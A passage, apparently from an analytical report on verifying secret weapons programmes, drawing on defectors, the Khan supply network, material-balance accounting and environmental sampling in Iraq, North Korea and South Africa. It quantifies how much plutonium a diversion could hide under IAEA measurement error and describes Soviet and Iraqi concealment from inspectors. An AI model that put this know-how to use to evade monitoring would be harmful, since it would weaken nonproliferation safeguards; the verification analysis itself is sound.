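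Quiet pressure produced the visits, and David Kelly credits the process with encouraging Yeltsin's admission. But for more than two years the Soviet government knew roughly what Britain and America had learned, while most other members of the treaty did not. Historians cannot yet properly judge Britain's part in the decision to keep this quiet, because the Prime Minister's file for the period is still closed (the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Defence (Biological and chemical weapons)* lists it as retained).

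### Ken Alibek

Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, reached the United States in 1992. As deputy director he had seen far more of Biopreparat than Pasechnik had, and he had led preparations for foreign inspectors since 1988. By his account, a task force spent the equivalent of $400,000 on inventing a civilian history for the sites, including blueprints for an imaginary defence plant that would explain the sealed rooms. One of the officials involved warned him that only the most gullible visitor would believe it. Alibek could therefore tell the Americans both what the institutes had done and how their staff had misled the 1991 visitors.

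His formal debriefing lasted until the end of 1993. Some American scientists doubted him, and one called his fear of a combined smallpox and Ebola weapon "sheer fantasy". Bill Patrick, who had developed biological weapons for the US Army before 1969, took him more seriously. The two had faced many of the same technical problems, which a fabricator would have found it hard to discuss with Patrick.

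Alibek's account also agreed with Pasechnik's. Both came from the same organisation and wanted a new life in the West, so they were not fully independent witnesses. But they defected three years apart, to different countries, and Alibek could only guess what Pasechnik had told the British.

He was less reliable on matters outside his own job, such as his claim about long-range missiles. He told his debriefers that Soviet forces had used a disease against guerrillas in Afghanistan, but his source was an officer's casual remark. He also wrote that Shevardnadze was not among the few leaders told about the programme, but Hoffman's papers show that Shevardnadze knew of the concealment and discussed it with others.

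David Kelly says Alibek's information was of considerable value in the later visits to Russia. US officials kept this defection secret too, and advised Alibek not to criticise Russia too bluntly. He became widely known only in the late 1990s. In 1998 a former colleague told him over a drink that somebody in Moscow could have him killed for $10,000.

### Mordechai Vanunu

Vanunu worked for nearly ten years as a technician in the underground plant at Dimona. He smuggled in a camera and took more than 60 photographs. Dimona laid him off in November 1985, along with 180 others, and he travelled to Australia, where he told his story to Peter Hounam, a reporter for the *Sunday Times*.

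The newspaper had reason to be careful, having published forged Hitler diaries three years earlier. Its reporters questioned Vanunu for four weeks and showed his evidence to nuclear scientists, including Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's weapons laboratory, interviewed him to look for scientific mistakes. Hounam (1986) reports in *Revealed* that Barnaby found none and noted that Vanunu knew the exact rates at which material flowed through the plant. The reporters could calculate plutonium output from these rates, which a technician who ran the equipment had good reason to remember.

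Israeli agents abducted Vanunu on 30 September 1986, five days before publication. The editor published the story, although some of the newspaper's executives wanted to delay or drop it and one was sure it was a hoax, as Hounam recalls in *Mordechai Vanunu*.

The photographs and the description of the plant have held up well, but the newspaper's estimate that Israel had 100 to 200 warheads is much less certain. According to Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*, the journalists calculated this number themselves. Vanunu's evidence implied that the plant produced about 40 kg of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs, or 200 over twenty years. But he had not watched the plant for twenty years, and a state need not turn all its plutonium into weapons. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle (2026), in *Israeli nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Israel has about 90 warheads today. Other analysts' estimates go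 as high as 300, according to Kristensen and Korda, in *Israeli nuclear forces*. The 1991 Iraqi defector was also less reliable on quantities than on sites.

Vanunu's disclosures changed what the public knew far more than what governments did. MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) noted a month later that they confirmed much of what experts already suspected. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. Vanunu served 18 years in prison, 11 of them in solitary confinement. In September 2026 he was still forbidden to leave Israel or speak to foreigners (Hall, 2026, *40 years later*). Kristensen and Knight-Boyle believe his punishment has discouraged other insiders from talking.

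### Libya and its suppliers

Libya could not make centrifuges itself, so it bought them from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had built up Pakistan's enrichment programme with designs taken from the Netherlands in the 1970s. Khan and a group of middlemen and engineers in several countries also sold centrifuge technology to Iran and North Korea. They offered Libya something close to a complete enrichment plant, with many of the parts from a factory in Malaysia.

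This arrangement saved Libya years of research but spread its secret among people it could not control. A foreign engineer may have no loyalty to the customer and no family within reach of its police. Other governments can also approach, arrest or pay him. British and American intelligence services were following Khan's Libyan business by about 2000. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had worked at the Malaysian factory, later said on Swiss television that he had tipped off American intelligence about a delivery to Libya.

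In October 2003 Britain and the United States had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port, where officials removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. On 19 December Libya announced that it was giving up its secret weapons programmes. Libyan officials had been talking secretly to the two governments since March, so the seizure did not start this process. Kelley, who inspected the programme afterwards, thinks Libya gave up a failing effort after watching the invasion of Iraq. Still, the captured parts made it very hard for Libya to deny what it had been buying.

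Intelligence agencies had missed a good deal. They did not know that Libya had drawings for a nuclear bomb until Libya told them. Libyan officials said the drawings were an unrequested gift from Pakistan and that they had never used them. Kelley's inspection largely supported their claim that they had done no weapons work. Officials who searched the *BBC China* also missed another container of centrifuge parts. It reached Libya in March 2004, and the Libyans reported it themselves.

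Suppliers also leave paperwork. In Iraq, inspectors collected tens of thousands of pages of telexes, brochures and purchase orders, mostly in English because the foreign companies used it. Kelley says that these were especially useful for tracing the routes goods took to Iraq, and that the findings helped governments improve export controls. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, recalled that Iraqi officials avoided ordering technical reports through the IAEA because "you might get asked questions" (O'Neill, 2001, *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies*).

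However, a seller often does not know what the buyer is making. Suppliers also have much less to reveal when a state can make most of its own equipment, as Iraq's electromagnetic programme showed.

### A simple model of leaks

Large programmes employ more people who might talk. To see how much difference this makes, suppose that each worker has the same small chance, *r*, of exposing the programme in any one year, and that everyone decides independently. The chance that nobody exposes it is then (1 − r) multiplied by itself once for every person-year of work. When r is small, this is almost exactly exp(−r × people × years). The chance of at least one exposure is therefore:

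P = 1 − exp(−r × people × years)

Biopreparat had around 30,000 staff and stayed hidden for about 15 years, until one decisive defection. That is one exposure in 450,000 person-years, so r is about 1 in 450,000. A project with 500 people that lasts three years, which might describe a secret computing site, has only 1,500 person-years:

P = 1 − exp(−1,500 ÷ 450,000) = 0.3 per cent

An estimate based on a single event is very uncertain. The usual 95 per cent interval runs from 0.025 to 5.6 exposures per 450,000 person-years. If the true rate were at the top of that range, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing no more than one exposure, and if it were at the bottom, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

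| Assumption | r, per person-year | Chance of exposure, 500 people over 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 1 in 18 million | 0.008% |
| Best estimate | 1 in 450,000 | 0.3% |
| High end of the interval | 1 in 81,000 | 1.8% |
| Only fully informed staff count | 1 in 3,200 | 37% |

The high end is about 220 times the low end. The 15 years were arguably not a fixed period, because they ended with the defection. Treating them as the wait for a first event lowers the top figure from 1.8 to about 1.2 per cent, which still leaves a very wide range.

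Whom we count matters much more. At Vector, only about 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared to know its real purpose. If the proportion was the same across Biopreparat, only about 214 people could have given a full account at any one time, and they would have worked about 3,200 person-years before Pasechnik left. If all 500 members of the small project knew its purpose and leaked at that rate, the chance of exposure would be 37 per cent. Vector may not have been typical, and people without the clearance could still have revealed something useful, so 37 per cent is probably an extreme figure. But it shows that a small team can still be exposed if everyone in it understands the work.

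The rate must also differ greatly between countries. Vanunu simply flew to Australia, while Pasechnik needed official permission to travel to Paris. Soviet and Iraqi workers also had more to fear for themselves and their families than Israeli ones. Screening varies too, since Vanunu kept his job at Dimona even though he led campus protests, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bombs Beneath the Sand*, while a Soviet institute would surely have removed him.

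The rate also changes over time within one country. Biopreparat went 15 years without a decisive defection, then had two in three years as the Soviet state weakened. An average over the whole period is probably too high for 1980 and too low for 1991. The estimate also comes from a programme that did leak, and including programmes that never did would lower it. The model therefore predicts poorly whether a particular project will leak, but it gives good reason not to rely on insiders to expose a small one.

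### Curveball

The opposite error is to believe an insider who is lying. In late 1999 Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, sought asylum in Germany. He made up a story for German intelligence about helping to build biological weapons factories mounted on lorries. The Germans passed about a hundred reports from him to American military intelligence, which knew him by the code name Curveball, but they did not let the Americans question him. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories and cited al-Janabi, without naming him, as an eyewitness who had supervised one of them.

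His story was plausible. He really was an engineer, he gave a lot of technical detail, and the idea was not new. Alibek's memoir describes a 1988 Soviet decree requiring mobile production equipment so that the programme could stay ahead of inspectors. The story was also hard to disprove, because if inspectors failed to find a factory, it might have been moved.

One testable part of al-Janabi's account was his description of a building at Djerf al-Nadaf, near Baghdad, where the lorries drove in at one end and out at the other. Satellite images showed a wall in the way, but American analysts thought it might be a temporary structure meant to deceive them. UN inspectors went there a few days after Powell's speech and found that the wall was real.

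After the invasion, investigators learned that al-Janabi had lost his job in 1995, about when he claimed to have started work on the lorries. CIA officers first met him in March 2004, and the agency withdrew his reports two months later. In 2011 he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had lied because he hoped to bring down Saddam Hussein.

### Checking informants and protecting them

A hundred reports from one man still count as one source. In his speech, Powell cited other informants on the mobile factories, but American military intelligence had already labelled one of them a fabricator, and its warning did not reach the people preparing the speech. A second source adds much only if he did not hear the story from the first and does not have the same reasons to lie.

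Pasechnik's account passed harder tests than Curveball's. Officials from two governments could question him, and experts then visited places he had described. Vanunu brought photographs, and scientists looked for mistakes in his account. Many of the Americans who read Curveball's claims saw only translated summaries, and they explained away the one piece of physical evidence that contradicted him. Checking an informant's account helps only if the people doing it are willing to accept results that count against him.

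Inspectors can find independent witnesses by interviewing people at suspect sites, but people rarely speak freely in front of their own officials. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may interview a plant's staff only with representatives of the host state present. By contrast, in November 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview anyone in private and to take people abroad with their families. By 7 March 2003, the inspectors responsible for biological and chemical weapons had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms.

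An employee's refusal to be interviewed is weak evidence of guilt, because even someone with nothing to reveal may fear what the police will assume. Inspectors can reduce the danger to employees by interviewing many of them for about the same length of time, so that nobody stands out, and by not going straight from an interview to the room the employee just described.

People who know an informant's name can also endanger him. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected in 1995. When UN inspectors interviewed him, Kamel ordered their interpreter out of the room, saying "He works for me!" Kelley adds that the UN had few ways of vetting such staff.

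Secrecy can keep informants alive, but it also makes them harder to check, and German secrecy about Curveball helped his story survive. It is better to let a few outside specialists question the informant, who is identified to them only by a false name, and then give analysts a record that separates what he saw from what he heard. Analysts also need to know when several reports come from the same person, though they do not need his name.

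## Counting what went in: material balances and their limits

Inspectors who have no informant can still check whether the quantities of material a state declares add up. Everything that enters a plant must still be there, have left, or have gone into something else, so the figures in a false declaration may not balance. Nuclear inspectors have relied on this since the 1970s, and UN inspectors used it in the 1990s against Iraq's biological weapons programme.

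The calculation, known as a material balance, covers one accounting zone over a set period, usually a year:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg, ships out 7,900 kg and ends with 570 kg. That leaves 30 kg unaccounted for, or nearly four significant quantities.

Whether that figure is alarming depends on the facility. At a store of sealed fuel assemblies, staff can count each item, as they could with AI chips, and the IAEA treats any figure other than zero as a problem to investigate. At a plant that processes plutonium as liquid or powder, staff have to estimate the amount by weighing, sampling and chemical analysis, and some of it sticks to the equipment, so the agency expects a figure other than zero. The figure can even be negative, meaning the plant seems to have gained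 plutonium.

### What a 1 per cent error can hide

The IAEA publishes the measurement error it expects when a plant closes its annual material balance. The values date from the 1970s and range from 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment to 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing. The figure for a separate store of waste is 25 per cent.

A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if nothing were missing, about a third of its annual balances would be off by more than 80 kg, so a shortfall of 30 kg would be little evidence of diversion.

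Inspectors therefore need to decide how large a shortfall should count as an alarm. In the 1970s an advisory group told the agency to aim for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms no more than 5 per cent of the time. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, an alarm set at 1.645 standard errors, or 132 kg, meets the second condition. But a real loss of exactly 132 kg would trigger it only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to mask part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors above the alarm level:

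(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg = 263 kg

| Plutonium actually missing | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

Taking enough plutonium for one bomb would raise the chance of an alarm by only about one percentage point. These round numbers are close to those of the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, for which *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) cites an estimate of 246 kg.

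More frequent balances would help. In one week the same plant would handle about 154 kg, and 3.29 times 1 per cent of that is only 5 kg, less than a significant quantity. This calculation leaves out the error in measuring what is inside the pipes and tanks, and it assumes a sudden theft. Somebody taking a little each week would stay below the alarm level for longer. Frequent balances also don't correct an instrument that always reads slightly low, since each measurement repeats the error. The main obstacle, according to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, is that a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, so doing one every week would leave no time to run the plant.

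Kuperman and colleagues accuse the agency of lowering its standard to match what its instruments could measure. That is a fair description, but accounting is not the only safeguard against theft of plutonium. Inspectors also use seals and cameras, although these cannot cover every pipe and valve. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), an American scientific assessment, was much more optimistic, concluding that safeguards like the IAEA's should detect any significant diversion from declared sites. Part of the disagreement is probably over what counts as "significant", because the council was mostly concerned with states that already had large arsenals, for which one more bomb would matter less.

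### Shortfalls at real plants

Large discrepancies have occurred at several civilian plants, and nobody has shown that any of the three described here involved theft.

At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, powder stuck to the inside of the sealed boxes where staff worked. By 1994 the plant's plutonium shortfall had reached about 69 kg, Lyman reports. The operator could measure the powder without removing it, but the instrument's error was around 15 per cent, too large to rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the boxes cut open. The operator resisted until an American campaign group made the dispute public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the shortfall was below 10 kg.

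In January 2003 Japan admitted that a nearby reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the estimated amount in the used fuel it received. A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kg of this to liquid waste, 12 kg to scraps of fuel casing and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman reasonably doubts such exact figures, because plutonium in waste is so hard to measure.

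Accountants had more success at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, in 2005. A broken pipe had leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or 24 significant quantities, and several safety indicators were not working. The staff who kept the plutonium accounts were the first to notice a problem, about eight months after the leak began, and confirming it took another month. Accounting can eventually catch a careless operator, but this was much slower than the IAEA's goal for separated plutonium, which is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

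### The growth medium and Al Hakam

Al Hakam, Iraq's biological weapons plant, stood in the desert south-west of Baghdad. Iraq presented it as a factory that made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide.

UN inspectors at first disagreed about Al Hakam. According to the chronology CBW Events, one team's internal report in 1994 concluded that nobody could use the plant to make biological weapons, which infuriated some members of the team. Other inspectors noticed equipment that did not suit the declared products. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996) gives the example of a dryer that produced particles too fine to settle on crops. Tucker, a former UN inspector, also writes that Iraq said only ten scientists had worked on what it called defensive research, yet there seemed to be no middle managers between the senior officials and the technicians. Inspectors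 eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians.

Purchasing records did the most to expose Iraq's covert programme. According to the Middle East Policy Council, inspectors discovered late in 1994 that an Iraqi state purchasing body had imported growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow microbes. Iraq had bought roughly 40 tonnes, which it said was for hospitals, although hospital laboratories use very little. The inspectors tried to draw up a balance of the medium and equipment that Iraq had acquired. *Unveiling the horrors* (1995), an article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, gives the amount in dispute as 17 tonnes.

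This balance was far cruder than those at nuclear plants, because growth medium spoils and a microbiologist can use it up without leaving any measurable product. But it was good enough because the gap was so large. Even a 10 per cent error in the total would have been only 4 tonnes, which could not explain the 17-tonne gap. The inspectors also had evidence from governments whose companies had sold to Iraq, and Iraq could not alter those companies' records.

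Iraq's leaders knew that their biological file was a problem. On 5 February 1995 Saddam Hussein and his senior advisers discussed how Rolf Ekeus, the head of the UN Special Commission, might interpret it, according to the Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995). On 20 June the commission reported in the UN's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) that Iraq had obtained or sought everything it needed to make biological agents and had not accounted for it. The commission found "a high risk" that Iraq had used at least part of it for weapons.

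### The admissions of 1995

The order of events only partly supports the many accounts that credit Hussein Kamel, a defector who had run much of Iraq's weapons work, with exposing the country's biological weapons. In August 2002 Dick Cheney, then US vice-president, cited Kamel's defection as evidence that defectors had often revealed more than inspections.

| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July | Iraq admits that it made biological agents for offensive use, but denies putting them into weapons |
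| 17 July | Saddam Hussein threatens to stop cooperating unless the UN eases sanctions |
| 4 August | Iraq hands over a "full" declaration that repeats the denial |
| 7 August | Kamel leaves Baghdad, and reaches Jordan the next day |
| 17 August | Iraq admits filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents |
| 20 August | Inspectors take possession of a large store of documents |
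| 22 August | Ekeus questions Kamel in Amman |

The first seven weeks of this sequence come from a second UN document, the *Note by the Secretary-General* of 11 October 1995, and the date of the interview comes from the *Note for the File* by the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM).

Iraq therefore admitted to the programme five weeks before Kamel left. The growth medium had made its denials hard to sustain, but Iraq also wanted an end to sanctions. For that reason, Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, had offered in May to deal with the biological question once the inspectors closed the chemical and missile files.

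Kamel's departure led Iraq to disclose the rest, including what it admitted about bombs and warheads. Iraq made that admission before Ekeus had met Kamel, apparently because it expected him to talk. Aziz said that Kamel had hidden the information without telling the country's leaders. This is hard to believe, because the record of the February meeting shows the leaders discussing what Ekeus might conclude.

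The new documents also showed that inspectors had been too confident about chemical weapons. In June the commission had said it had a good overall picture of Iraq's chemical programme. When inspectors confronted Iraq with the documents after August, it acknowledged a much larger effort to make and store the nerve agent VX. The chemical accounts had looked nearly complete partly because inspectors did not know that some entries were missing.

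During the interview in Amman, Kamel did not dispute Iraq's claim that it no longer had chemical or biological weapons, but in 2002 that part of his evidence received much less attention than his defection. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 under a promise of pardon, and gunmen killed him within days. Inspectors blew up Al Hakam that June.

### Checking a declared history

A state that joins the NPT after years of nuclear work has to declare the material it already has. To judge whether that declaration is complete, inspectors need to reconstruct what the state's plants produced before inspections began. They did this in North Korea and South Africa at about the same time, with very different results.

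North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. Its government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste and compared them in two ways.

- **Age.** One isotope, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241, and half of it does so in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then indicates when the separation took place. The samples pointed to work in several different years.
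- **Matching.** Some plutonium always stays behind in the waste, and it should have the same mix of isotopes as the plutonium taken out of the same fuel. North Korea's waste and product did not match, so there had to be some plutonium that inspectors had not seen.

The samples proved that North Korea's declared history was false but could not show how much plutonium was missing. Estimates ran from a few grams to enough for one or two bombs. The amount depended on how much fuel North Korea had taken out of its reactor, and the government refused the special inspection that might have settled this. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, cited the case alongside Iraq's as concrete proof that members would break the treaty.

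South Africa joined the NPT in 1991. Two years later it announced that it had built nuclear weapons in the 1980s and dismantled them. Kelley, who took part in the inspections, says there were seven devices. The main question was whether South Africa had kept back any highly enriched uranium.

An enrichment plant only sorts uranium, so the uranium-235 that goes in has to come out somewhere. In an example from the National Research Council, a plant takes in a tonne of natural uranium containing 7.1 kg of uranium-235. It produces 4 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, which contains 3.6 kg of uranium-235, and 996 kg of depleted uranium at 0.35 per cent, which contains the other 3.5 kg. If the operator declared only 3 kg of the enriched uranium, 0.9 kg of uranium-235 would be missing.

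South Africa gave inspectors the operating records of its enrichment plant and access to the people who had run it. The first calculations did not balance, but after more work on the records, the agency concluded that the declared amount of enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have made. Without the records and the staff, inspectors might have been left with an unexplained discrepancy, as they were in North Korea.

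The programme's small size also helped. The council notes that physicists can estimate the past output of some plutonium reactors to within about 2 per cent from impurities in the graphite of the core. For the nine such reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, which made 76.4 tons of plutonium, that still leaves an uncertainty of about 1.5 tons, or nearly 190 significant quantities. Even with full cooperation, neither the United States nor Russia could account for its past production to within one bomb. For a programme that had made 500 kg of highly enriched uranium, an error of 2 per cent would be only 10 kg.

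The weapons were harder to account for than the uranium. South Africa had already destroyed most of them and most of the records, and Kelley writes that checking this part of the story was beyond the agency's usual abilities. A few specialists managed it through cooperative visits. Kelley's first lesson for future inspections is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors can analyse it thoroughly.

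### "Unaccounted for" and "still there"

Iraq did the same on a much larger scale. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed weapons, equipment and documents, although the Security Council had ordered it to destroy its weapons under international supervision. Baute calls this Iraq's most damaging act of concealment. It left inspectors with few reliable records of what had happened to weapons that Iraq had certainly made or bought.

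Inspectors dug to try to establish what had been destroyed. In 1995, they sampled pits where Iraq said it had buried a chemical used to make VX. They found the chemical, and the size of the pits roughly fitted the declared quantity. Residue in the ground can confirm that a substance was dumped, but inspectors can't tell from it whether the amount was 40 tonnes or 50.

In 1992 Iraq declared that it had destroyed 89 missiles, but the real number was 83. The UN found that Iraq had inflated the figure to hide that it was making missile engines itself. After that, inspectors had good reason to distrust any claim of destruction that came without proof.

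In January 1999 the UN commission declined to give any material balance for Iraq's biological weapons because it had "no firm basis for either side". It did not know how much Iraq had made or how much it had destroyed.

By 2003 American leaders were presenting these gaps as if they were stockpiles. In January President George W. Bush listed quantities of anthrax, botulinum toxin and nerve agent that Iraq had not accounted for, and said it had given no evidence of destroying them. Powell made a similar case to the Security Council in February. Hans Blix, by then head of the UN inspectors, warned the Council against assuming that the missing items existed, though he did not rule it out.

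Iraq did not have the weapons it was suspected of hiding. The Iraq Survey Group found after the invasion that Iraq's capability "was essentially destroyed in 1991", although Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild it once sanctions ended. Its findings on anthrax show how inspectors could rightly doubt Iraq's accounts while governments wrongly believed that it still had weapons. A former member of the programme said that Iraq had used about 550 kg of growth medium it had declared "lost", and had made much more anthrax than it admitted. Iraq's declaration was false, as the inspectors had thought, but the Iraq Survey Group saw only a very small chance that Iraq had kept any of the undeclared anthrax until 2003. Even with the country under occupation and its scientists in custody, the investigators could not document that Iraq had destroyed all of it.

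Iraq's accounts would almost certainly have shown a gap whether it had hidden its weapons or destroyed them without keeping records. The gap was therefore very good evidence that Iraq had broken the rules, but almost no evidence of which it had done. To find out, governments needed evidence of something that would exist only if the weapons did, such as guarded stores or people maintaining them. Intelligence agencies believed they had such evidence, most famously from Curveball, and the unexplained quantities made his story easier to accept.

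Governments had reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had lied repeatedly and inspectors had only recently returned after a long absence. But they mistakenly treated Iraq's failure to prove that it had destroyed the weapons as proof that it still had them.

### The cheater's dilemma

Iraq suffered heavily over weapons it no longer had, and historians have asked why it did not prove they were gone. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer uses captured Iraqi records to argue that a state in this position has no safe choice. If it keeps hiding its past violations, outsiders assume it is hiding weapons too. If it confesses, it proves that it lied, gives inspectors new questions to ask, and may be punished for what it reveals without getting relief from sanctions.

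Iraq's admissions in the summer of 1995 were the most honest it had yet made. By December the UN was still trying to verify the new information and was increasingly worried about Iraq's missile work, and the sanctions stayed in place. Some of that worry was justified, but officials in Baghdad could easily have concluded that confessing did not help them.

Iraq's false declarations also made its later, accurate ones harder to believe. Tucker describes how Iraq tailored each declaration to what it thought inspectors already knew, so that the declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. A state that does this cannot easily show that it has disclosed everything, because its last, honest declaration looks just like the earlier false ones.

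Braut-Hegghammer adds that Saddam Hussein did not fully control the people carrying out his policy. Scientists and officials who had spent years hiding documents had reason to fear both the inspectors and their own government, and they did not always cooperate when ordered to. Outsiders who saw Iraq as a tightly run dictatorship took this behaviour for a single plan to deceive.

The main rival explanation is that Saddam Hussein was bluffing about having weapons. In 2004 he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond to his keeping inspectors out. That fear may help explain why he kept them out after 1998. Bluffing is a less convincing explanation for the winter of 2002–03, when Iraq let inspectors back in and, by Kelley's account, cooperated extensively. A leader who wanted Iran to believe in the weapons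 would hardly have invited the UN to show that they did not exist. By then, Iraq could not produce records it had destroyed or never made, even though it could open any building the inspectors named.

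## Physical traces: particles, outbreaks and images

Iraq could destroy its records but not remove every grain of uranium from its laboratories. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre explains in *Environmental sample analysis* that every process releases a little of its material, however well sealed. Inspectors can look for that material, and an accidental release may also leave sick people and dead animals. Satellites can photograph buildings and measure heat. Such evidence does not depend on honest declarations or good memories, but someone still has to interpret it correctly.

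### From a swipe to a finding

Environmental sampling usually starts with a swipe, a 10 cm by 10 cm cotton cloth. An inspector wipes it over a surface where dust settles, then seals it in a bag. Inspectors can also collect soil, water and plants, but material becomes very diluted outdoors. Swipes are small enough for inspectors to take several at each spot, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002). Inspectors work in pairs to avoid contaminating the samples. One handles the used swipes and the other handles the equipment (IAEA's *Detecting nuclear material smaller than a pin*).

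Staff at the agency's laboratory near Vienna relabel the samples so that analysts cannot tell where they came from. They measure the radiation without opening the bags, and at least two laboratories then examine the samples in detail. The staff also send out blank swipes and swipes with a known amount of material, to catch laboratories that find too much or too little.

Analysts can dissolve the whole swipe and measure the average composition of its uranium and plutonium, a method called bulk analysis. They can also search for single particles by lifting dust off the cloth with a sticky carbon disc and putting it in an electron microscope, where heavy elements show up brightly. The microscope takes four to six hours to search a few square millimetres.

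Analysts measure the uranium's enrichment with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight. It makes one image of the uranium-235 on the disc and another of the uranium-238, and the ratio between them gives the enrichment of each particle. A single run can cover several thousand particles. Spectroscopy (2025), a trade magazine, describes a slower method used as a cross-check, in which analysts irradiate the particles, find them by the tracks they leave, and measure them one at a time.

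An invented example shows why single particles matter. Suppose a fuel factory has declared that it handles only uranium enriched to 4 per cent. A swipe from it carries 1,000 uranium particles of equal size, of which 999 are at 4 per cent and one is at 90 per cent. Bulk analysis would give:

(999 × 4 + 1 × 90) ÷ 1,000 = 4.09 per cent

Small differences between batches of fuel could easily explain that figure, but they could not explain a particle at 90 per cent.

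The last step is to compare the results with the state's account of what the site has done. If the two do not match, the laboratory rechecks its work, analysts test a stored duplicate, or inspectors go back for more samples. The agency analyses more than 400 samples in an average year.

### The particles from Tuwaitha

The IAEA first used these methods in Iraq in 1991, when bombing and Iraqi clearance crews had left little equipment to inspect. The United States may already have had a hint from similar evidence. In December 1990 Iraq released Western hostages, some of whom it had held near nuclear sites. One official told Albright and Hibbs that particles taken from the hostages, reportedly from their clothing, were evidence of electromagnetic separation. Officials did not consider this conclusive until they had more direct information, and would not say what the particles were made of.

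The first eight inspections in Iraq produced 464 samples of dust, soil, plants, water and building materials, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995). Some contained uranium whose isotopes did not match anything Iraq had declared. The biggest surprise was uranium with almost no uranium-235 left in it. One sample had only 0.06 per cent, while commercial enrichment plants leave about 0.3 per cent in their waste.

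That figure practically identified the method as electromagnetic separation, in which each isotope has its own collector and very little uranium-235 strays into the one for uranium-238. Lasers can also produce uranium this depleted, but nobody believed that Iraq was ahead of the West in laser enrichment. The 0.06 per cent sample came from a collector that inspectors had recovered, so it was not strictly an environmental sample.

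The Office of Technology Assessment says the samples played a key part in disproving Iraq's cover stories. The samples probably did more to confirm the programme than to expose it. Only 83 of the 464 came from the two inspections that ended before Iraq admitted to enrichment on 7 July, and by then the inspectors also had the defector's account and their photographs of the magnets.

According to a United Nations document from the autumn of 1991, samples from four places in and around Tuwaitha regularly contained uranium enriched to 93 per cent that differed from the French reactor fuel. This suggested a secret stock of bomb material, but none ever turned up. The particles may have come from outside Iraq. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that a scientist from an American nuclear laboratory apparently carried particles from home to several Iraqi sites, causing false readings. It does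 not identify the affected samples, so it is uncertain whether this explains the 93 per cent uranium.

The agency's staff believe they would easily have discovered the weapons work at Tuwaitha if they had routinely taken swipe samples there in the 1980s, unless Iraq had moved the work elsewhere.

### Date, place and purpose

A particle's isotopes are very good evidence of what happened to the material. Uranium-236 shows that the uranium has been in a reactor. Highly enriched uranium at a plant that should make only reactor fuel strongly suggests that somebody ran the plant differently at some time.

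The date is harder to establish. Analysts can date plutonium from its americium, as they did in North Korea, but a single particle gives them very little to measure. A plutonium particle one micrometre across contains roughly ten billion atoms. If 0.5 per cent of them were plutonium-241, about 20 million atoms of americium would form in ten years. Uranium decays much more slowly, so a similar particle of weapon-grade uranium would gain only a few thousand atoms of thorium, the decay product used to date it. Either measurement gives the age of the material, but the particle could have landed on the wall many years later.

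Particles also travel on shoes, clothes and second-hand machinery, so inspectors may find them in a building where nobody ever processed uranium. The agency later faced this problem in Iran. Radioactive material already in the surroundings can also mislead inspectors. In Iraq, they found a building whose concrete contained almost enough natural uranium to count as ore, and they had to allow for fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

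Purpose is the hardest thing to prove, because some research reactors run on the same highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs. Inspectors can show that undeclared enrichment took place, which is enough to establish a violation, but they need documents, designs or witnesses to show that somebody meant to build a weapon.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

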